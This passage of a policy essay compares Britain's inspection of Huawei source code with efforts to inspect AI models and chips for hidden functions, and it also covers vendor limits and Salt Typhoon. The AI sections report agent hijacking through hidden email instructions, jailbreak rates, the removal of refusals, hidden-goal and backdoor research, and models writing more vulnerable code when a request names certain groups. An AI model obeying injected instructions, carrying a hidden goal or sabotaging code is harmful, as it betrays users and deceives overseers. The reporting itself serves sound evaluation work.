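| memcpy | Copies a block of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | 11% |
| strcpy | Copies text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | 22% |
| sprintf | Assembles text from parts | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | 9% |

Overall, about one call in eight was unsafe. Some of the source code also made unsafe calls look safe. Programmers had defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that ran the unsafe version. Another definition called a safe function but gave it the size of the incoming data instead of the size of the available space, so the size check could never fail. The board concluded that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

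Huawei also gave the inspectors more work than necessary. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five different versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei replied that all five versions belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so British officials could not rely on inspections of Huawei's products in other countries.

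### From full to limited assurance

In 2016 the board advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that any national security risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". An article in the Taipei Times (2016) said the centre could "perhaps" be a model for managing the risks of Chinese involvement in critical national infrastructure. The board repeated its 2016 advice in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), although by then it knew about the missing source code and the failed builds.

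In July 2018 the board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance". One reason was that the inspectors still couldn't connect the code they examined to the software in use. The other was that many of Huawei's products ran on an old operating system from another company, which would stop normal support in 2020, often years before Huawei planned to retire the products. The board kept the lower verdict in 2019, when it saw "no material progress", and again in 2020, when it saw limited progress.

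Limited assurance was a judgement about whether Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The board stressed in 2020 that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. The NCSC could offer even this much assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects in existing equipment fairly well understood. It expected new products to be harder to manage.

The earlier verdicts now look too generous. The board was more confident in 2016 than in 2019, although in 2016 the inspectors knew far less about Huawei's code and did not have all of it. A government that read only the first few reports would have thought that inspection had solved the problem.

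In 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering, and the evidence fits that explanation, since a spy would have no reason to leave 374 full or partial copies of OpenSSL in a base station. But this judgment covered only the flaws officials had found, so it did not rule out an undiscovered backdoor. Any attacker with enough access could still have used the known flaws to read traffic or shut down parts of a network, though the NCSC knew of no case of this in Britain.

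People drew very different lessons from these reports. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), thought the findings supported American concerns about the company despite the absence of state interference. A year later the trade magazine Computer Weekly, in *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*, read the board as saying that all the perceived risks were manageable, which was more reassuring than the board's own wording.

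### Whether the centre succeeded

The NCSC considered the discovery of so many defects "an indication of the model working properly", and there is a good case for this view. The centre's warnings let operators protect themselves from flaws they probably would not have found alone. Huawei also fixed many problems once officials insisted. By the end of 2019, it and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the circuit boards that used the old operating system. They dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, and 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter of the boards. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year.

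The case against the centre is that the same kinds of defects kept recurring. GCHQ first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of its code and build tools, and inspectors were still finding serious failures in 2018. Huawei promised better security in 2012, but the board could discern no improvement. In 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering, but the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan by the 2020 report. In 2021 the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's products during the previous year.

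Inspection could not establish Huawei's intent either, because even perfect code would not have shown how the company would respond to an order from Beijing. The NCSC had based the arrangement on the assumption that Huawei followed good industry practice. But Huawei's code was disorderly, which made it harder for inspectors to spot anything out of place.

The centre failed largely for lack of enforcement. It found the problems and explained them clearly, but Huawei could keep selling to British operators while it missed deadlines and offered inadequate plans. Two years of limited assurance did not lead to a ban. When the government allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G in January 2020, it made the centre's continued work a condition. Ministers reversed that decision in July, but *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that the technical assessment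 had not fundamentally changed. If ministers had tied each new contract to a verified improvement, Huawei would have had a much stronger reason to change its engineering.

### The same scrutiny for every vendor

Huawei responded to the 2020 report by calling for officials to evaluate every vendor against an equally strict standard. This was in its interest, but it was also a fair point. Britain never published a comparable study of Ericsson's or Nokia's code, so nobody can tell from the board's reports whether Huawei's was unusually bad. Its rivals' products may also be full of old components and unsafe functions. Whatever such a comparison showed, Britain would still have a reason to treat Huawei differently, because Ericsson and Nokia do not answer to the Chinese government.

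Inspecting every vendor this way would be difficult. The centre needed nearly 40 people with rare skills and top security clearance to examine one company's British products. Vendors would also have to hand over their most valuable code, perhaps to dozens of governments.

The mobile industry has a cheaper alternative, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which the GSMA launched in 2019. Independent auditors review how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and an accredited laboratory then tests a product against security requirements written by 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards. All the large vendors can use the same scheme, and operators in any country can use the results.

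NESAS is a much shallower check. The laboratory tests how the finished product behaves, for example by sending it malformed messages, but does not have to examine the source code or prove where the binary came from. In 2020 Huawei announced that its 5G base stations had passed. The British inspectors had recently found only limited improvement in its 5G products over its 4G ones, and no evidence of the transformation it had promised. Both results can be correct, because a product can pass standard tests even if its code is very hard to maintain. NESAS is useful for setting a minimum standard for all vendors, but Britain would not have learned most of what it did in Banbury from these tests.

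### After the last published report

In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, because American sanctions were disrupting its supply of testing equipment. The board published its last report in 2021. Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, shelved the next one, according to a Telegraph story that City AM repeated in *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The centre was still working in Banbury at the time.

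The government later closed the board as well. In June 2024 the technology ministry confirmed that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it (TelcoTitans, *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*). These arrangements may be stronger, but they are internal, so the public has lost its main source of information about Huawei's code.

British operators still need someone to evaluate the Huawei equipment they are allowed to keep. The government proposed in the *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* of 2022 that operators submit this equipment to HCSEC. The *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* refers instead to evaluation under a "Risk Mitigation Strategy". Since 14 April 2023, operators have been able to use the equipment only if it has had such an evaluation and they reasonably consider the risk under control.

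The centre's company still exists. It filed accounts for 2024 and confirmed its registered details in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. The government has not published how many products the centre's staff still examine or what they have found since 2020.

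## Inspecting AI models and chips for hidden functions

HCSEC's inspectors had Huawei's source code but for years could not prove that British networks were running it. Inspectors of an open-weight AI model can download the same file that customers run, but no one can give them readable source code that explains what the model will do. Programmers write ordinary software to train and run the model, but its behaviour comes almost entirely from its weights.

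### What inspectors can learn from weights

A programmer who wants a base station to copy calls to a third party has to write instructions for it, and an inspector who finds them can work out what they do. An AI model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts in tiny steps as the model trains on an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion of them. Each one contributes slightly to a vast range of answers, so an inspector cannot open the file and look up a section on Taiwan or American defence contractors.

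Inspectors can run the model on their own computers as often as their budget allows, change a single word in a question and measure how the answers shift. They can also record the activity inside the model as it runs. Researchers have linked some patterns of activity to particular ideas, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program, but they can explain only part of what happens in a large model.

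In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. An HCSEC for AI would therefore want the training data too, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish.

### US government tests of Chinese models

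The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a series of tests of Chinese models. The department has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| Model | Results published | What CAISI tested | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, political answers | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
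| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, political answers | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, security, refusals | Similar to an American model released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain) | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | Well behind the best American models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

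NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first study, which compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The most striking results were about security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something like an email so that someone else's AI agent will read and obey them. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to obey than those using leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, or wording requests to get around a model's usual refusals. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

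These weaknesses resemble the unsafe memory functions in Huawei's base stations, because any attacker can exploit them and their presence doesn't show that anyone planted them. Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored versions of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the study contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. He was right, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond the results when he said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

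Later tests make it harder to blame the models' nationality. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, which comes from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. It also withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws. Refusals are weak protection in any open-weight model because anyone with the model file can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars.

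CAISI has been useful for checking developers' claims. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results and found V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. Some of those tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained for them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyberattack skills. CAISI also reported results that favoured DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

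CAISI's mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. None of the findings on these models mentions such a search, so the House committee's warning that ordinary evaluations may miss important differences applies to the government's own tests.

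### Insecure code and political answers

A model that writes worse code for certain customers would be harder to notice than one that refuses to help them. The American security company CrowdStrike tested R1 for this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It ran the open weights itself so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. Researchers wrote 121 versions of each of 50 programming tasks and gave each version to the model five times. Most versions added a detail about whom the code was for. These details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

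When the prompt included no such detail, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 gave 250 answers to each version of the prompt, so 68 answers to the Tibet version contained vulnerable code, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Mentioning Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning.

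CrowdStrike used another AI model to grade the answers, which was 91 percent accurate on a sample that a human also graded. Its mistakes would distort the comparison only if they depended on whom the code was for. With so many versions, a few will look unusual by chance. But several of the unusual ones involved subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the effect is probably real.

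CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Training the model to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. American developers can also influence their models' politics. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses R1 alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.

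A later result is closer to what procurement officials fear. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to write hackable code when told that it was working for an American defence contractor. The model also wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. These results don't show whether anyone intended the difference. A useful next test would be whether American models write worse code for a Chinese defence contractor. Meanwhile, customers can leave their names out of their requests and check the code they receive, since it is ordinary source code that people can read.

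Political slant is easier to find, since Chinese rules openly require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were still fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 repeated them in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. CAISI later used a larger set of questions to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so an inspector who tested it only in English would have missed most of the slant.

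### What a safety certificate could promise

CrowdStrike found the problem with Tibet because its researchers guessed that Tibet might matter. Other hidden behaviours may have triggers that no inspector would think to try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some models could contain planted behaviour that no practical test would detect, even if the inspector had the complete model.

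This doesn't mean that anyone has done so in a commercial model, but it does mean that a laboratory can't honestly certify a model as free of backdoors based on tests alone. An honest certificate would list the tests that a particular file had passed and the date. It would still be useful, because testing can catch accidental faults and clumsy sabotage. A defence ministry worried about a foreign intelligence service would also have to decide whether it trusted the people who trained the model.

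### Proving which model is running

A certificate is only useful if customers can tell they have the model the inspectors tested. For a downloaded file, this is much easier than it was for Huawei's software. Customers can compare the file's hash, a digital fingerprint, with the one on the certificate. The developer can also add a digital signature, which only someone with its secret key can produce. Linking the weights to the training data, the closest analogue of binary equivalence, is much harder. Inspectors would need good records or a repeatable training run.

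| Evidence | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The customer has the file that inspectors tested | Who made it and how it behaves |
| Developer's signature | Someone with the developer's key approved the file | Whether the developer is honest |
| Signed training records | What the developer said at the time about its data and methods | Whether the records are true and complete |
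| Repeated training run | The stated data and code produce these weights | Whether the data contains anything harmful |

A model's name identifies it less precisely than a hash of its file. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai, its developer, seemed to use that version for its own customers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It warned that Z.ai's online service might still give different results, especially on security. Customers of an online service don't have the model file, so they can't calculate its hash. They would need the provider's hardware to sign a statement of which model it had loaded. Some recent chips can do this, but customers would also have to trust the chipmaker.

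Training records would be more convincing if the developer saved copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors could choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. This would take far less computation than repeating the whole training run, though inspectors might miss a false record of an interval they didn't check.

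Repeating the whole run would be expensive. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model it built R1 on, took 2.8 million hours of chip time and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. The result also might not match the original exactly, because thousands of chips working together may add numbers in a different order each time, and small rounding differences accumulate. Engineers would have to design the run to be repeatable from the start. Huawei's unpredictable compilers caused a similar problem for HCSEC. Even if the results matched, someone would still have to search the training data, which for V3 came to 14.8 trillion word fragments.

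A model's training data may also include another model's answers, as it did for DeepSeek's smaller versions of R1. CrowdStrike tested one built on Meta's Llama and found the same biases as in R1, often stronger. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports similar concerns from the network equipment company Cisco, whose research found that country-of-origin labels can hide which models a product depends on and what behaviour it has inherited.

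### AI institutes compared with HCSEC

AI inspectors have easier access to the finished product than HCSEC had. Huawei could take 12 weeks to deliver its equipment and code, whereas CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. Access is worse before the weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before that point, but could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release. HCSEC, however, could ask Huawei's engineers for explanations and obtain their build tools. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and downloading a model gives it no right to see the training data.

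Unlike HCSEC's inspectors, who worked for Huawei, CAISI's inspectors don't work for the companies they test. But CAISI has a different conflict of interest, because it belongs to a department that promotes American AI. Its mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Outside auditors checked HCSEC every year for interference by Huawei, and CAISI would benefit from similar checks for interference by politicians.

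The White House may already have interfered with what CAISI publishes. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let it continue, partly because its work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Earlier that month, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* had ordered the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. CAISI published two more assessments of Chinese models in July, so if there was a ban, it was short or incomplete. Secrecy makes sense for a test that would teach attackers something, but it also prevents companies from acting on the warnings.

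Neither institute has the influence over Chinese developers that British officials had over Huawei. Those officials couldn't always get Huawei to improve its engineering, but they could make it patch urgent flaws. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Unlike operators of Huawei base stations, users can fix a faulty model themselves by retraining it, but first they have to learn about the fault.

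The American government has more influence when it is the customer. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy through the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency. Unlike Huawei, a supplier that could lose a contract over a bad result has an incentive to fix problems. Chinese developers sell little to the American government, so these evaluations would mostly put pressure on American companies that build products on Chinese models.

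### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

With chips, the Chinese government suspected an American supplier. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on the chips it could sell in China. In July 2025 the US government agreed to let sales resume after a three-month halt. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had earlier acted against Micron, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked for documents but published no evidence.

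Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also have no kill switches and never should, because hackers would eventually learn to use them. Nvidia had as much commercial reason to say this as Huawei had to deny spying. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains a backdoor, but outsiders can't easily rule one out.

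Inspectors could run the chip for months and watch for unexpected network traffic, though a hidden function waiting for a signal would produce none. They could also study the software that controls the chip, if Nvidia gave them the source code. To examine the circuits, they would have to grind the chip down layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. In 2023 German researchers used microscope images to look for 40 small changes in four types of chip and found 37. The three they missed were all in the chip with the finest circuits, which are still much coarser than the H20's.

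The German researchers had the original design files to compare with their images. That method can reveal whether a factory secretly altered a chip, but a backdoor that Nvidia itself designed would match the files. To find one, Chinese inspectors would need to understand a design with tens of billions of transistors, which is among Nvidia's most valuable secrets. The examination also destroys the chip, so inspectors would have to assume that the other chips were the same.

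A data centre can protect itself more cheaply by cutting its chips off from the internet, so that they can't receive a remote shutdown command or send data out. This removes most of the danger without anyone having to take a chip apart, but it wouldn't stop a chip designed to fail on a certain date, and staff would have to bring in software updates by hand.

### Why location checks look like backdoors

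Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with location verification. American officials wanted to catch smugglers who were sending restricted chips to China through other countries.

A chip's location can be checked without satellite navigation. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless he extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server. The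 check gives only a rough area, and officials need servers close to where the chips should be.

A check like this requires a secret key in the chip, regular contact with an outside server and software that the customer may not be able to inspect. A kill switch could use all three, although the check itself doesn't need to read the customer's data or be able to turn off the chip. An official who discovers a smuggled chip will also want to respond, and disabling it remotely is an obvious next step. Beijing's suspicion is therefore reasonable even if Nvidia's denial is true.

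Covert tracking has made assurances that chips contain no hidden functions harder to believe. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. The devices were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips, but that would give a Chinese buyer little reassurance.

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed monitoring software that could, among other functions, estimate a chip's location from response times. Data centres could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on their machines. This answers much of the objection about hidden functions, since customers could inspect the code or decline to install the software. But a voluntary check won't catch many smugglers, because they can decline it as well.

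## Limiting a supplier's role instead of excluding it

Inspectors can't prove that a product has no hidden functions, but a government that still wants to allow the supplier can try to limit the damage the product could do. Britain chose this approach for Huawei in January 2020. Australia had studied it in 2018 and decided it would not work for 5G.

### Britain's three limits

In its advice of 28 January, the NCSC (2020) assumed that some attacks on British networks would succeed, and wanted operators to build networks that could contain them. It told operators to keep high-risk vendors out of the core network entirely. This covered the systems that authenticate phones, hold subscriber records, connect to the internet and carry out police wiretaps, as well as the shared computers on which they run. A supplier with access to the core could reach every customer, and the NCSC judged that risk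 unmanageable.

A high-risk vendor could supply at most 35 percent of an operator's 5G radio access network. The NCSC measured this share both by the number of base station sites and by the traffic passing through them. An operator that used Huawei only in big cities might have it at 20 percent of its sites but send half its traffic through them, which would break the traffic limit. The cap was a compromise between the danger from Huawei and the danger of having too few suppliers. Without Huawei, most operators would have been left with Nokia and Ericsson, and a serious fault in either company's equipment would have affected more of the country. The advice does not include a calculation showing why the cap should be 35 percent rather than 25 or 45.

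The third limit kept high-risk vendors away from some sites important to national security. A base station near a military headquarters can record which phones come and go, which helps identify the people who work there. The radio encryption that protects calls and data also ends at the base station, so the equipment can read anything an app has not encrypted separately. High-risk vendors also could not supply sensitive networks, such as those that run safety systems in critical infrastructure. Government networks could still send their traffic over public networks containing Huawei equipment, because they had their own protection and did not rely on the public network for security.

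Operators could use only one high-risk vendor in a network, so they could not combine 35 percent from Huawei with 35 percent from ZTE. They had three years to comply. BT, which was over the limit, expected compliance to cost about £500 million.

The core ban did most to reduce espionage, and the cap did most to reduce dependence, since each operator had to keep a second supplier's equipment working. The limits were weaker against sabotage. The cap applied to each network nationally, so an operator could stay within it and still use only Huawei radios in one region. High-risk vendors could also supply the management software for their own equipment, and someone who controlled that software could have shut down all of an operator's Huawei sites at once.

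That July, ministers replaced the limits with a ban for reasons unrelated to whether the core could be protected, so nobody learned how the limits would have worked in practice.

### Australia's case against the division

Australia had made the opposite judgment on 23 August 2018. Morrison and Fifield (2018), in *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, explained that earlier networks kept their sensitive functions in a protected core, separate from the radios at the edge. In 5G those functions would gradually move towards the edge, and the distinction would "disappear over time". An attacker could then use edge equipment to get around the core's protections. The ministers said the government had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough. They told operators to avoid vendors likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from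 a foreign government", without naming any.

A former official at the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, described the work behind this decision in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020). The official's team imagined having China's legal power over a 5G vendor and asked whether anyone could stop them from exploiting it. They wrote pages of possible safeguards but concluded that a capable intelligence service could get past them all. Vendors need access to every part of a 5G network to maintain it, and a single update can replace code that inspectors have checked. The official also argued that 5G functions run as software in one cloud environment and can move to wherever they run most efficiently, so an operator could never be certain where the sensitive ones were.

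The British rules partly answer this argument, because they banned Huawei from certain functions wherever in the network those were performed. If an operator moved the software that routes customers' traffic to a computer beside a mast, it still could not buy that software, or the shared computing system beneath it, from Huawei. The boundary would still exist, though it would be harder to defend because the operator would have to guard it at many sites instead of a few data centres. The change has also been slow. In May 2025 Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC, 2025) still described the distinction as "disappearing over time", in nearly the same words as seven years earlier.

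The former official had a better argument about disruption. Whoever controls the radios can cut people off, however well the operator protects the core. Britain responded to this risk with the 35 percent cap, and the official asked which parts of the network the British were prepared to put at risk. The cap doesn't resolve that problem, since losing a third of a mobile network during a crisis would be a disaster even if the rest worked. But the official conceded that 4G networks already had this weakness. The argument therefore counts against high-risk vendors in any radio network, whether or not 5G erases the core, although Australia's 2018 guidance applied only to 5G.

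Australia still has to manage supplier risk after excluding vendors. Its Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) accepts that some exposure to foreign governments' orders may be unavoidable because supply chains are global and a few companies dominate the market for certain components. It expects operators that outsource network management to log everything the contractor does and to be able to cut off the contractor's access without anyone else's agreement.

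### Duties that apply whoever made the equipment

Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act of 2021, which gave ministers the power to ban Huawei, also placed security duties on every operator. These duties took effect in October 2022 and apply regardless of where the equipment comes from. A code of practice sets out 258 measures that large and medium-sized operators can take to comply, with deadlines from March 2024 to March 2028. Operators can use other methods, but Ofcom may ask them to justify doing so.

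The science and technology ministry, DSIT, published a revised version in June 2026, the *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026). Operators were told to expect it to take effect around mid-July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2026). The revision focuses particularly on third-party administrators, which are outside companies whose staff can log in and change a network. Those staff can include a vendor's support engineers. A workstation at such a company should be able to reach only one operator's network at a time, so that a break-in there doesn't spread to several operators. Cloud providers now count as third-party administrators too. An operator that uses one must understand what would happen if its cloud lost contact with the control plane, the system that manages it.

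The code requires operators to consider whether the amount of equipment sharing a supply chain risk is manageable, rather than setting a fixed limit like the 35 percent cap. This requirement is more flexible and can apply to an American or a Swedish supplier, but it is much harder to enforce.

Industry persuaded ministers to soften parts of the revised code of practice. Ministers had proposed restarting network equipment at least once a month, which removes malicious software that exists only in a device's memory. Comms Council UK's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) reports that ministers settled for restarts based on risk. DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026) estimates that the revisions will cost each operator £1.9 million to £3.2 million at first, and up to £445,000 a year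 afterwards.

Compliance so far is patchy. Ofcom (2026) supervises 38 operators under the code, seven of them with annual revenue above £1 billion. At least four of those seven found it uneconomic or impractical to test new equipment properly before signing a contract. About half were likely to miss the deadlines for controlling who can log in to their systems. Some operators also trusted other telecom companies as suppliers without checking their security. Ofcom didn't think any of this serious enough for a formal investigation. Operators reported only nine cyber security incidents in the year to September 2025, and Ofcom is trying to find out whether there really were so few.

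### How Salt Typhoon got in

In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into some of the largest US carriers. By the end of December the White House had counted nine victims of the campaign, known as Salt Typhoon. According to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), officials said the campaign let China locate millions of people and record phone calls. The hackers also reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

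One of the two main public accounts of how the hackers got in comes from Cisco Talos, the research arm of the American company that made many of the affected routers. Talos found that they had used stolen logins in every Cisco break-in it investigated except one, where they had probably exploited a flaw that Cisco disclosed in 2018. They kept access to one network for more than three years.

In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries put more weight on faulty products than Cisco had. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) lists flaws that the hackers had exploited in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Two of the Cisco flaws were ones that Talos, Cisco's security research group, had found no evidence of the hackers using. Cisco has an interest in blaming stolen passwords rather than its own software, but the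 agencies also drew on more investigations, so both accounts may be accurate for the victims each examined. The agencies had not seen the hackers use any flaws unknown to the makers, and they called the question of how the hackers got in a "critical information gap".

All the products on the agencies' list come from American companies that Western governments accept as suppliers. Neither account suggests that those companies helped the hackers or planted the flaws. Once inside, the hackers changed router settings to copy traffic and used trusted connections to move from one carrier to another. The news site The Record reported from a White House briefing that a single administrator account at one carrier could reach more than 100,000 routers.

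The Salt Typhoon hacks are good evidence that a vendor ban doesn't keep a foreign state out of a network. They also weaken the former Australian official's claim that hacking had become so difficult that access through a vendor would be "game-changing", because the hackers needed only old security flaws and stolen passwords. They broke into large carriers, while the American removal programme dealt almost entirely with small ones.

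The campaign is much weaker evidence that bans are pointless. The large American carriers did not run their networks on Huawei equipment, so the campaign can't show what China would have done with a vendor inside those networks. A vendor's engineers would not have needed stolen passwords or unpatched flaws, and their logins would have looked normal. Carriers can remove hackers by changing passwords and repairing routers, but to remove the company that maintains their base stations, they have to replace the base stations.

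British-style duties might have limited the damage. Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser, said she had asked British officials whether their rules would have prevented the attack. They replied that they would have found and contained it faster, California Insider reported. The officials were judging their own rules, and the agencies also observed the same hackers' activity in Britain. But their answer is plausible because it is modest. Restricting what each administrator can reach would have made a stolen password much less useful, though it would not have prevented the theft.

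### American duties made and withdrawn

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the FCC tried to create similar duties. It ruled that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which makes carriers build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, also obliged carriers to secure those networks against unlawful interception. Carriers that neglected certain security practices could therefore be breaking the law, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). The commissioners also proposed that carriers draw up cyber security plans and confirm them to the FCC every year.

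Under a new chairman, the commissioners voted two to one on 20 November 2025 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The FCC (2025) called the ruling unlawful and ineffective and said that carriers had already improved their security after months of talks with the agency. The carriers' trade groups, USTelecom, CTIA and NCTA, agreed, arguing in their *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that prescriptive rules had hindered carriers and that carriers needed to adapt quickly to complex threats.

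The legal objection is serious because the FCC had drawn a general security duty from a law about wiretaps. The claim that carriers no longer needed binding rules is less convincing. Talos reported stolen passwords and weakly protected login details, which are basic failures that take little agility to fix. The FCC withdrew duties on network operators only a month after it widened its equipment bans, although Salt Typhoon had exposed weaknesses in how those operators ran their networks.

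### Running a model on isolated servers

Customers can limit an AI supplier's role more completely than Britain could limit Huawei's, because they can run an open-weight model day to day without the developer's involvement.

| | Espionage | Disruption | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the developer's online service | The developer receives every request | The developer can change or stop the model at any time | High if products rely on that one service |
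| Running open weights on isolated servers | The developer receives nothing | The developer can't stop or alter the copy | Low for the current model, but the customer still needs someone to make the next one |
| Barring the model from sensitive tasks | Lower for the data it can't see | Lower for the most important work | Little change elsewhere |
| Capping one supplier's share | Little change, since a small share can include the worst secrets | A smaller outage | Lower if the alternatives really work |

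Isolating a model starts with its files, because some formats for weights can carry code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers, but some models also need extra code from the developer, which the customer should read before running. The server should then have no route to the internet. A model that works as an agent and can browse websites or send email breaks this isolation, because it can pass on data without any help from its developer.

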